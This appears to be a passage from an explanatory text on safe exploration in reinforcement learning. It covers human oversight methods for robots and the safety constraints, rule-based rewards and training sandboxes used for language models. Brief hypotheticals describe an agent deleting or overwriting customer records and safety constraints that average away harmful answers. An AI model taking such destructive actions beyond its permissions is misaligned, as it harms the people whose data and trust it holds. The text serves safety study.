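In the same study, researchers then trained a real car with a person ready to take over. During the first 10,000 steps, the car drove almost at random and the person took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The takeover rate then jumped but fell again by step 60,000. By step 80,000, the car completed the route without help. An operator who had relaxed as takeovers became rarer would have been least prepared when the first pedestrians appeared.

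## Asking a person before acting, or having behaviour judged

An operator who watches a robot for hours may miss the moment when they need to intervene. If the robot instead pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and lets a person choose its next action, the person only has to be available, and can decide before any harm occurs. People can also judge a robot's past behaviour, or simulated behaviour that is never carried out, and the timing of these judgements largely determines how much harm they prevent.

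### Pausing in unfamiliar surroundings

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, propose a training method that loosely follows the way people raise children. They call the person who trains the agent its parent. Before each step, the agent checks how often it has already asked for help in the same surroundings. If it has asked f times, it asks again with probability

pᶠ

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that engineers choose. In surroundings where it has never asked, f is 0 and the probability is 1, so it always asks. After three questions, the probability is 12.5% if p is 0.5, but still 97% if p is 0.99.

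Each question works as follows:

1. The agent draws two different actions from its policy and presents both.
2. The person picks the better one. They can also answer "either", or reject both as too dangerous, in which case the agent draws two new actions.
3. The agent carries out the chosen action and stores the answer.
4. Training adjusts the policy to make the preferred action more likely relative to the other.

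The fourth step treats the policy's own probabilities as a prediction of the person's answer:

P(person prefers a to b) = π(a | s) / (π(a | s) + π(b | s))

If the delivery robot's policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.4 and braking 0.1, the predicted chance that the person prefers braking is 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 20%. When the person picks braking, training raises this figure, so the robot learns to brake without a reward or a collision.

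The rest of the time, the agent acts alone and records some of its behaviour in short clips. The person later compares pairs of clips that start in the same state but with different actions, and the policy learns from these comparisons in the same way. Any harm in the clips has already happened by the time the person sees them.

### The same number of answers, but far fewer deaths

Frye and Feige tested the method on a small island, drawn as a grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into the water. They trained agents from scratch until each had learned the optimal policy, and repeated this 1,000 times for each method. The table shows the averages.

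| Method | Deaths during training | Questions before acting | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons of clips only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Few requests for guidance (p = 0.5) | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Many requests for guidance (p = 0.99) | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Learning from comparisons instead of rewards prevented most of the deaths, even though the person's answers came too late to stop any particular death. Asking before acting reduced deaths further, from 47 to 0.6, with about the same number of answers. The cautious agent still died occasionally, presumably because it didn't always ask. After ten questions in the same surroundings, for example, it acted alone about 10% of the time.

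The parent in these experiments was a program that calculated the value of every action exactly, so it never made an error. A person who gave a wrong answer 2% of the time would make about one mistake in 49 answers, and a single mistake on the island can be fatal.

The island also suited the method because every danger was one step away and visible in the neighbouring squares. On a street, two stretches of pavement may look equally familiar to the robot even though a child is standing behind a parked car on one of them. Frye and Feige suggest that a neural network could estimate familiarity in complex environments. They add that the agent should present its actions in a form a person can understand, perhaps a video forecast, rather than as raw motor commands.

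### How an agent can surpass its teacher

If a person judges only single actions, the agent learns to be as short-sighted as those judgements. Frye and Feige therefore lengthen the clips that people judge in stages, a process they call maturation. The agent first learns from one-step clips, then from two-step clips, and so on. A person may recognise a good move only when the clip also shows what it led to.

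A person may reject a clip if they can't see the benefit of its later steps. For example, someone who can see only one move ahead in chess may reject a two-move clip whose last move prepares a checkmate two moves later. To avoid this, the agent takes the first move from the policy it is currently training and the last from the policy it trained on one-move clips, which already chooses final moves that the person understands.

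With perfect judgements and an environment without chance, this procedure is equivalent to value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy:

V_T(s) = max over a of [ r + V_(T−1)(s′) ]

Here T is the clip length, r is the reward for action a, and s′ is the next state. V₀ is the value the person would expect from following their own policy. Increasing T by one adds one step of planning.

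Frye and Feige tested maturation in a garden where the agent had ten steps to water as many dry plants as possible. The programmed parent's policy of walking clockwise round the garden watered about two plants. After training on clips of one to four steps, the agent watered nearly as many plants as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, which watered more than five. But it needed 1,000 comparisons at each clip length, or 4,000 in total, for a very small garden. The clips also show actions the agent has already taken, so an agent that surpasses its parent still has to try new actions before anyone can judge the results.

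### What theorems promise about asking for help

PARENTING has no proof that it avoids irreversible mistakes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a guarantee for an agent that can hand individual decisions to an advisor. The difficulty is traps, which are states that permanently ruin the agent's prospects. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent can't safely find out by itself which action leads to a trap, but it can watch what the advisor does.

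Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. As it gathers evidence, it drops hypotheses that become too improbable. It takes an action on its own only if every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide.

The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can still learn to outperform it. Let T = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so that T is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The limit on delegations grows in proportion to T^(1/4), and the limit on average reward lost per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). If T becomes 10,000 times larger, the limit on delegations becomes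 about ten times larger and the limit on reward lost per step falls to about a tenth.

These limits also grow with the number of hypotheses, and a list 100 times as long makes both at least 1,000 times as large. The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states. A small risk also remains that the agent drops the true hypothesis by bad luck and then enters a trap.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow for situations that never repeat exactly. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor is perfectly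 safe.

For example, suppose a robot makes a million decisions and asks for help in 1,000 of them. It meets 10,000 kinds of situation equally often, each with two possible actions, and knowing the safe action in one kind gives no clue about the others. The robot has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If each carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

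(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 1 in 77,000

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, "local generalisation", is that an action the mentor chose in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If the mentor braked for a pedestrian 3 metres away, braking is also sensible at 3.1 metres. The second is that the agent knows a set of possible mentor policies that contains the true one and is simple enough to learn from examples. For some of these sets, the situations must also be partly random rather than chosen entirely by an opponent.

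The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to improve its predictions. It therefore rarely chooses wrongly, and when it does, the same action was right in a similar situation, so the mistake adds little risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. The method does not remove the risk in the mentor's own choices.

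A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though some mistakes are permanent. The limit on questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is now the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The next table shows what this formula gives for a million steps if all constant factors are left out.

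| Measurements per situation | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

The number of questions rises so fast because the agent has to ask them across the whole space of situations. Data recorded before training could reduce the number. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and according to the paper, detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem. The theorem proves that an agent can learn safely from a mentor and gradually become independent, but a robot with a camera might have to ask at almost every step.

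### Judging behaviour that never happened

A person can also judge a danger in simulation, so that the agent never has to approach it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, then uses that model to generate imaginary clips. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent then plans its actions with both models.

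Random clips would mostly show ordinary behaviour, so ReQueST searches for informative ones. It solves

maximise J(clip) + λ log p(clip)

where J measures how useful the clip would be, p is its probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how realistic it must be. The program generates clips for four purposes:

- Some clips make several copies of the reward model disagree, because labels for these are likely to change its predictions.
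- Others have the highest predicted reward. If the person labels such a clip as bad, the reward model was about to encourage a mistake.
- Clips with the lowest predicted reward show dangers that the agent would rarely meet.
- The rest differ as much as possible from all earlier clips.

In one test, the agent learned to navigate a square with a trap in the upper right corner. It started training in the lower left corner, but its final test started in the upper right. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used labels of real behaviour during training, failed in 75% of the final tests because their agents rarely came near the trap while learning. All the labels came from a program that knew the true rewards.

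### A test with human raters

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, having been told to go everywhere but not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings were used to train a network to predict future camera images. Raters then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge.

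An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the arena's size. All the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes during the initial exploration, and Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent these. The ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent, which received the true rewards, collected all three.

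In another version, two red blocks transmitted the ordinary agent's reward, which increased as the blocks got farther apart. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent learned the task because its reward came from the raters' curves, although it sometimes touched the blocks when they were close to its path.

The method is far from ready for a delivery robot. Before acting, the agent imagined 128 possible sequences of actions and chose the best. Planning a roughly 15-second episode took 15 minutes on 50 machines, about 60 times slower than real time. The imagined apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long predictions could degrade into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues also chose settings for the reward model based on how well the agent performed in the arena itself. With a real robot, each poor setting could cause an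 accident.

### Where the model of danger comes from

A network can't learn what a fall looks like from recordings without falls. In the original navigation test, ReQueST could place the imaginary agent anywhere in the square, including the trap, without predicting how it would get there. The program that labelled the clips already had the trap's location, so all the information about danger came from the labels. This worked because the agent's position alone showed whether it was safe. In most tasks, the model also has to predict the events that lead to harm.

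Reddy and colleagues collected data for their environment model by having the agent act at random, and they acknowledge that it may visit unsafe states while doing so. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm over all of them. They also suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures.

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether safe demonstrations are enough. They deleted every recording that contained a fall or a touched block, retrained the environment model, and had raters judge new clips from it. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to stay away from the edge because raters gave the lowest score for being too close to it, and the safe recordings included many close views of the edge.

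This solution needs a warning zone between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a single movement of the gripper breaks the cup with no warning zone in between. Engineers could record falling plastic cups instead and hope that the model applies what it learned to porcelain. Raters must also be able to recognise the danger, and people must be able to explore the environment safely. In a task like flying a helicopter, only a few experts could provide the recordings.

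### Labels after the act

Sometimes people recognise unsafe behaviour only once they see it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses such judgements to learn the cost function of a constrained problem whose reward is already known. In each round of its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the agent completes a batch of episodes, an evaluator labels segments of them as safe or unsafe, and the program updates its cost estimates and the policy.

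A segment counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, so the label doesn't show which state was to blame. RLSF gives every state the label of its segment and relies on repetition to separate them. With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe approaches

number of times in safe segments / number of times in all segments

If a state's estimated probability of being safe is below one half, RLSF gives it a cost of 1. For example, if a stretch of pavement beside a busy crossing appears 20 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.4, so RLSF treats it as unsafe even though the danger was on the crossing. If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. The only errors are therefore safe states marked as unsafe, and a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned cost also meets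 it under the true cost.

However, this proof assumes that every state has appeared in the labelled data, including every unsafe state. RLSF can't get a label for a collision until it has happened, so the label can only help prevent later ones. If the delivery robot makes 50 trips between two rounds of labelling and a new habit causes a collision on one trip in ten, it will collide five times on average before anyone labels the first collision.

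To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests labels only for episodes that contain enough states not yet in the labelled data. With about 1,950 requests, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or by the uncertainty of the cost estimates did with 2,000 requests each. It also lets the evaluator review new behaviour, where unknown dangers are most likely, but only after the agent has tried it.

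Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with a Lagrangian method that received the true cost function. The table shows three of their eleven benchmark tasks. The first two restrict where a simulated robot may go, and the third restricts its speed. The Lagrangian method's figures come from the best of several runs, while RLSF's are averages over six runs.

| Task | Reward, true cost | Reward, RLSF | Violations, true cost | Violations, RLSF |
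|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

RLSF learned a useful cost function from one label per episode, although the labels came from a script that knew the true cost. The violation figures are shares of steps and don't show the total harm during training. In simulated driving, the untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and Chirra and colleagues had to label individual states instead.

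One robot's accidents can help train another. Chirra and colleagues used the cost function learned with a simple simulated robot to train a four-legged one without further labels. In the circling task, the second robot broke the constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained with the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. The second robot learned with a Lagrangian method, which penalises violations without blocking them, so engineers would have to use the learned cost function in an override to prevent its first accident.

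### Why a learned reward does not make exploration safe

Developers can also train a reward model on comparisons of clips, an approach they use for language models too. Frye and Feige point out that a learned reward doesn't by itself prevent unsafe exploration, because the agent still tries dangerous actions while it searches for a policy with a high reward. A model-free agent receives a low learned reward, like any other penalty, only after the harmful action. PARENTING avoids this delay by training the policy directly on the person's answers, and ReQueST avoids it by scoring imagined results before the agent acts.

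A reward model can also match every comparison and still lead to the wrong policy. In one of Frye and Feige's grid worlds, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where the box stays forever, or take a longer route that does no permanent damage. One reward model gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for the damage. A second does the same but also subtracts 1 point at every step.

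| Route | Steps | Total under the first model | Total under the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Avoids permanent damage | 7 | 1 | −6 |

When two clips have the same length, the second model subtracts the same amount from both, so engineers can't tell from the comparisons which model is right. But the routes differ in length, and under the second model the agent prefers the damaging one. Engineers can adjust the average reward until the agent behaves well, but they must repeat this for each new task. Frye and Feige describe these adjustments as another form of unsafe exploration, since engineers may discover a wrong setting only after the agent has done the damage.

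## Written rules and human judgements in training language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model's actions are pieces of text. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes generating an answer as a Markov decision process. The first state is the user's prompt. At each step the model adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the longer text is the next state. The answer ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers then scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

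### Exploration by sampling

The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. With enough samples, rare answers turn up regularly. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful and it generates 64 answers during training, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

A harmful answer hurts nobody if only a grading program processes it, but people may have to read answers to judge them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers may also inspect or deploy models partway through training. A model acting as an agent can run commands, edit files or send messages, and these actions can do damage immediately.

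### Starting from a model that already behaves well

Developers rarely begin reinforcement learning with an untrained model. They first fine-tune it to imitate answers written by people, much as the delivery robot can start by copying a careful driver. If the examples include refusals of dangerous requests, the model already refuses many such requests before it starts to explore. This reference model, π_ref, also serves as an anchor. Training maximises

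E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model π has drifted from the reference. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's answers, and β sets the price of drifting.

The two models are identical at first, and the penalty discourages large changes, so early answers mostly resemble the human examples. But a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to a prompt with probability 1 in 10,000, and β is 0.1. If training raises this to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 0.036 and the penalty only 0.0036 points. The change still increases the average reward after the penalty if the reward model rates the harmful answers just 0.37 points higher than the others. The penalty also doesn't discourage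 harmful answers that the reference model already gives, because repeating them doesn't move the model away from the reference.

### Rules that grade and rules that block

Written rules usually enter training through the reward. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote a list of principles in plain language. A language model used these principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its choices. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models, which Claude uses to rank possible answers for training, among other things.

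*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, breaks a policy on refusals into short statements, such as whether an answer sounds judgemental. A language model estimates whether each statement is true of an answer, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward. Suppose a reward model for helpfulness gives an answer with dangerous instructions 4 points and a polite refusal 1 point. If the rules subtract 5 points for dangerous instructions and add 1 for a polite refusal, the totals are −1 and 2, so the model being trained learns to refuse.

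The rules lower the score only after the model has written the instructions. This may not matter for text, because developers can withhold the answer until a program has checked it. But a tool action often takes effect before anyone grades it. If an agent deletes a folder of customer records to free up disk space, a low score afterwards doesn't restore the records.

A permission rule that allows deletion only in a temporary folder would block the command before it ran. This is an override like the handwritten rules for the delivery robot, and it has the same weakness. If the rule covers only deletion, the agent could still overwrite the records with empty files.

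### Limits on average harm

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two. People compare answers once for helpfulness, which trains a reward model, and once for harmlessness, which trains a cost model. The original aim was to make every answer harmless, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average cost and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

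Peng and colleagues show how misleading the average cost can be. On their scale, an answer is safe if its cost is zero or less. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

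Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero. The two costs then become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. This reduced the number of unsafe answers during training, but like any penalty, it applies only after the model has produced an unsafe answer.

An average can also hide rare, severe harm, as with the delivery robot's collisions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole range of costs with the reference model's, matching the worst answers with the worst and the best with the best. Their models gave less harmful answers than models trained with *Safe RLHF* and were about as helpful. However, their training constraint adds up only the improvements, so a large improvement in ordinary answers could hide the worst answers getting worse, unless developers give the worst ones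 nearly all the weight.

Other papers prove guarantees about the result of training, but not about every intermediate model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that produces a safe final model with high probability, and tests it on three small language models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves that a primal-dual method can approach the best policy that meets the safety constraints, using human judgements alone and no reward model.

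### A barrier that acts before the limit

Chen and colleagues require every policy run during training to satisfy the harmlessness constraints. This includes the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries out to find the direction of improvement. Let R(θ) be the average helpfulness of a model with parameters θ, H(θ) its average harmlessness and b the lowest harmlessness that developers accept. The constraint margin is H(θ) − b, and training maximises

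R(θ) + η log(H(θ) − b)

where η is a small positive number. With several constraints, there is one logarithm for each. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, which creates a barrier just inside the limit. The gradient, meaning the direction in which the objective rises fastest, is

∇R(θ) + (η / margin) ∇H(θ)

The factor η/margin sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the limit. If η is 0.01, the factor is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 and 1 at a margin of 0.01. Suppose a small change to the model would gain one unit of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness it gives up. At a margin of 0.1, training favors the change because each unit of lost harmlessness counts as only a tenth of a unit. At a margin of 0.01, the gain and loss cancel out. At smaller margins, the loss outweighs the gain, so training favors the opposite change. A Lagrange multiplier,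 in contrast, grows only when the measured cost is over the limit.

The barrier works only if the algorithm knows roughly how large the margin is and doesn't jump across the limit in a single update. Chen and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and several people say whether each answer is harmless, yes or no.
2. The program estimates the margin from these judgements and subtracts an allowance for error.
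3. The program shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction and samples a second answer to a prompt. People say which of the two answers is more helpful and which is more harmless. The program repeats this for many prompts, with a new direction each time.
4. It estimates the gradient from the comparisons and updates the model, with a limit on the size of the update.

### From yes-or-no judgements to a safe update

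The second step assumes that people agree more often when an answer is further from the limit. Under the usual formula for this, if a share p of the judges call an answer harmless, its harmlessness exceeds b by

ln(p / (1 − p))

An answer is at the limit when judges are evenly split on whether it is harmless, and 0.41 above the limit when 60% of them call it harmless. The program averages these values over the batch and subtracts an allowance for error. If the average is 0.10 and the allowance is 0.04, the margin is 0.06. With η at 0.01, the allowance raises the factor η/margin from 0.10 to 0.17, so the algorithm is more cautious when the estimate is uncertain. Without the allowance, an overestimate would weaken the barrier, especially near the limit, where a small error changes the factor most.

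In the third step, the original and altered models use the same random numbers to choose their tokens, so their answers are identical up to the first token where the change in parameters makes a difference. If the program sampled the two answers independently, they could differ widely by chance even if the models were the same, and people's comparisons would mostly reflect chance. Using a new direction for each pair also matters, because an estimate based on one shared direction can be far off even though it is right on average, and one bad update is enough to break a constraint.

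The fourth step limits each update so that the margin shrinks by at most half of its cautious estimate. If that estimate is 0.06, the updated model keeps a margin of at least 0.03. The algorithm also keeps the random shifts in the third step small enough that the altered models meet the constraints. Chen and colleagues prove that the barrier prevents repeated halving from shrinking the margin below a minimum proportional to η. Their proof assumes that whenever the model is close to breaking some constraints, a single change can increase its margin on all of them.

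### The guarantee and the number of judgements

The main theorem has two parts. With a probability that developers can set as close to 1 as they like, every model run during training satisfies all the constraints. The final model's helpfulness also comes within roughly ε of the best that any compliant model could achieve, apart from an error that depends on how flexible the model is. Without constants and logarithms, the number of human judgements needed grows as

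ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

where d is the number of parameters that training adjusts. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256 and the second by 128. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term, which dominates for very small ε, doesn't depend on d. But it is the larger one only if ε is below 1/d⁵. For just eight parameters, that means an ε below 1/32,768. At a more realistic ε of 0.1, the two terms are 100 million and 328 billion. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 32, and large language models have billions of them.

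Chen and colleagues simulated all the judges in their experiments. The experiments used far fewer judgements than the formula suggests, but still too many for people to make. Each training run with a language model needed 524,288 judgements per round, or about 157 million over 300 rounds. At five seconds each, these would take people about 218,000 hours.

### Results in a small test problem

The first experiment used an artificial decision problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. Chen and colleagues compared their barrier method with Liu and colleagues' primal-dual method, after extending the latter to handle several constraints. Both methods started from a policy that met every constraint and ran for 2,000 rounds with ten random seeds. In the high-noise version, they had fewer samples and eight judges per question instead of 64. The reward gap in the table is the difference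 between a policy's reward and that of the best compliant policy. This gap started at about 1.44.

| Method | Noise | Policies that broke a constraint | Worst margin, including altered policies | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Barrier | High | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

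The barrier method never broke a constraint, but it closed only about 60% of the reward gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. The primal-dual method closed most of the gap but broke a constraint in about two thirds of rounds. Its average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, which matches its theoretical guarantee. Every setting that Chen and colleagues tried for the primal-dual method broke a constraint in at least 33% of rounds, so poor tuning doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

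Better estimates allow the barrier method to take larger steps. Doubling the number of answer pairs reduced the final gap from 0.58 to 0.48, while sampling the two answers of each pair independently increased it to 0.65. Paired sampling therefore sped up progress in this test. Neither change led to a violation, because the cautious step size kept training safe.

### Results with a language model

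The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze all of them and trained only eight added numbers, which adjust the model's internal signals. They chose the adjustments by comparing how the model processed safe and unsafe answers, and more and less helpful answers, from an existing dataset. When they derived the adjustments from the model's weights alone, changing the eight numbers hardly affected helpfulness or harmlessness. They also set the eight numbers' starting values to make the model more cautious.

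Two existing models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on scales from 0 to 5, and a program turned these scores into yes-or-no answers from 256 simulated judges. The average harmlessness had to be at least 2.25. The starting model exceeded this by about 0.89 and had a helpfulness score of 2.39. The table includes a run that ignored harmlessness.

| Method | Models with an estimated margin below zero | Worst estimated margin | Helpfulness, last 100 rounds |
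|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

In the run that left out harmlessness, the safety margin fell to about −0.9 within 60 rounds, so a safe starting model gives little protection once training rewards something else. The barrier method let the margin shrink to about 0.17 and held it there, with a modest loss of helpfulness. The primal-dual method's helpfulness averaged 2.94 overall, but only 2.86 in the rounds when it complied.

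The result for the barrier method is less certain than "0%" suggests. Each estimated margin has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the worst margin of +0.025, so the true margin may have fallen slightly below zero. Each altered model also gave only one answer, so the researchers could check the average margin of all the altered models in a round, but not whether each one complied.

### What the guarantee does not cover

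The theorem assumes that developers already have a model that meets every constraint with some margin, much as SOOPER requires a safe fallback policy. Developers must also give the algorithm the maximum rate at which harmlessness can change as the parameters change. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues measured this rate and multiplied the result by five. If harmlessness changed faster than that somewhere they hadn't measured, an update that looked safe could cross the limit.

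The constraint applies to the average over answers, so single answers can still be harmful. If 95% of a model's answers score 3.3 for harmlessness and 5% score 0, the worst possible score, the average is about 3.14. That gives a margin of 0.89, the same as the starting model's in the experiment. This model would count as safe in every round despite its harmful answers.

Developers could score each answer 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it isn't, and require an average of 0.999. That would limit harmful answers to one in 1,000, but the margin above the required average could never exceed 0.001, and estimating such a small margin would take an enormous number of judgements. This method can't ban harmful answers completely, because the barrier needs a margin above zero and no model could exceed a required average of 1.

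The judges can make mistakes that collecting more judgements doesn't correct. If no judge notices that a piece of medical advice is dangerous, they all call it harmless and the estimated margin goes up. Replacing people with AI judges would make 157 million judgements affordable, but the guarantee would then cover only what the AI judges recognise as harmful.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

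When an agent acts on real systems, a single bad action can matter more than its average behavior, so developers also restrict what it can reach during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models during research in sandboxes, which are computer systems closed off from the outside. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models use a stored copy of the web instead. If the isolation holds, an agent that tries to post a message or place an order during training can't affect anyone outside. Developers don't have to foresee each harmful action, as they would with a list of forbidden commands, but they do have to find every route out of the training environment.

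OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse.

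Isolation also limits what the agent can learn. A saved copy of a website doesn't respond to an order the way a live shop does, so an agent may not discover what some of its actions do until developers connect it to real systems. If it continues to learn there, it needs permission rules or a person's approval for irreversible actions.
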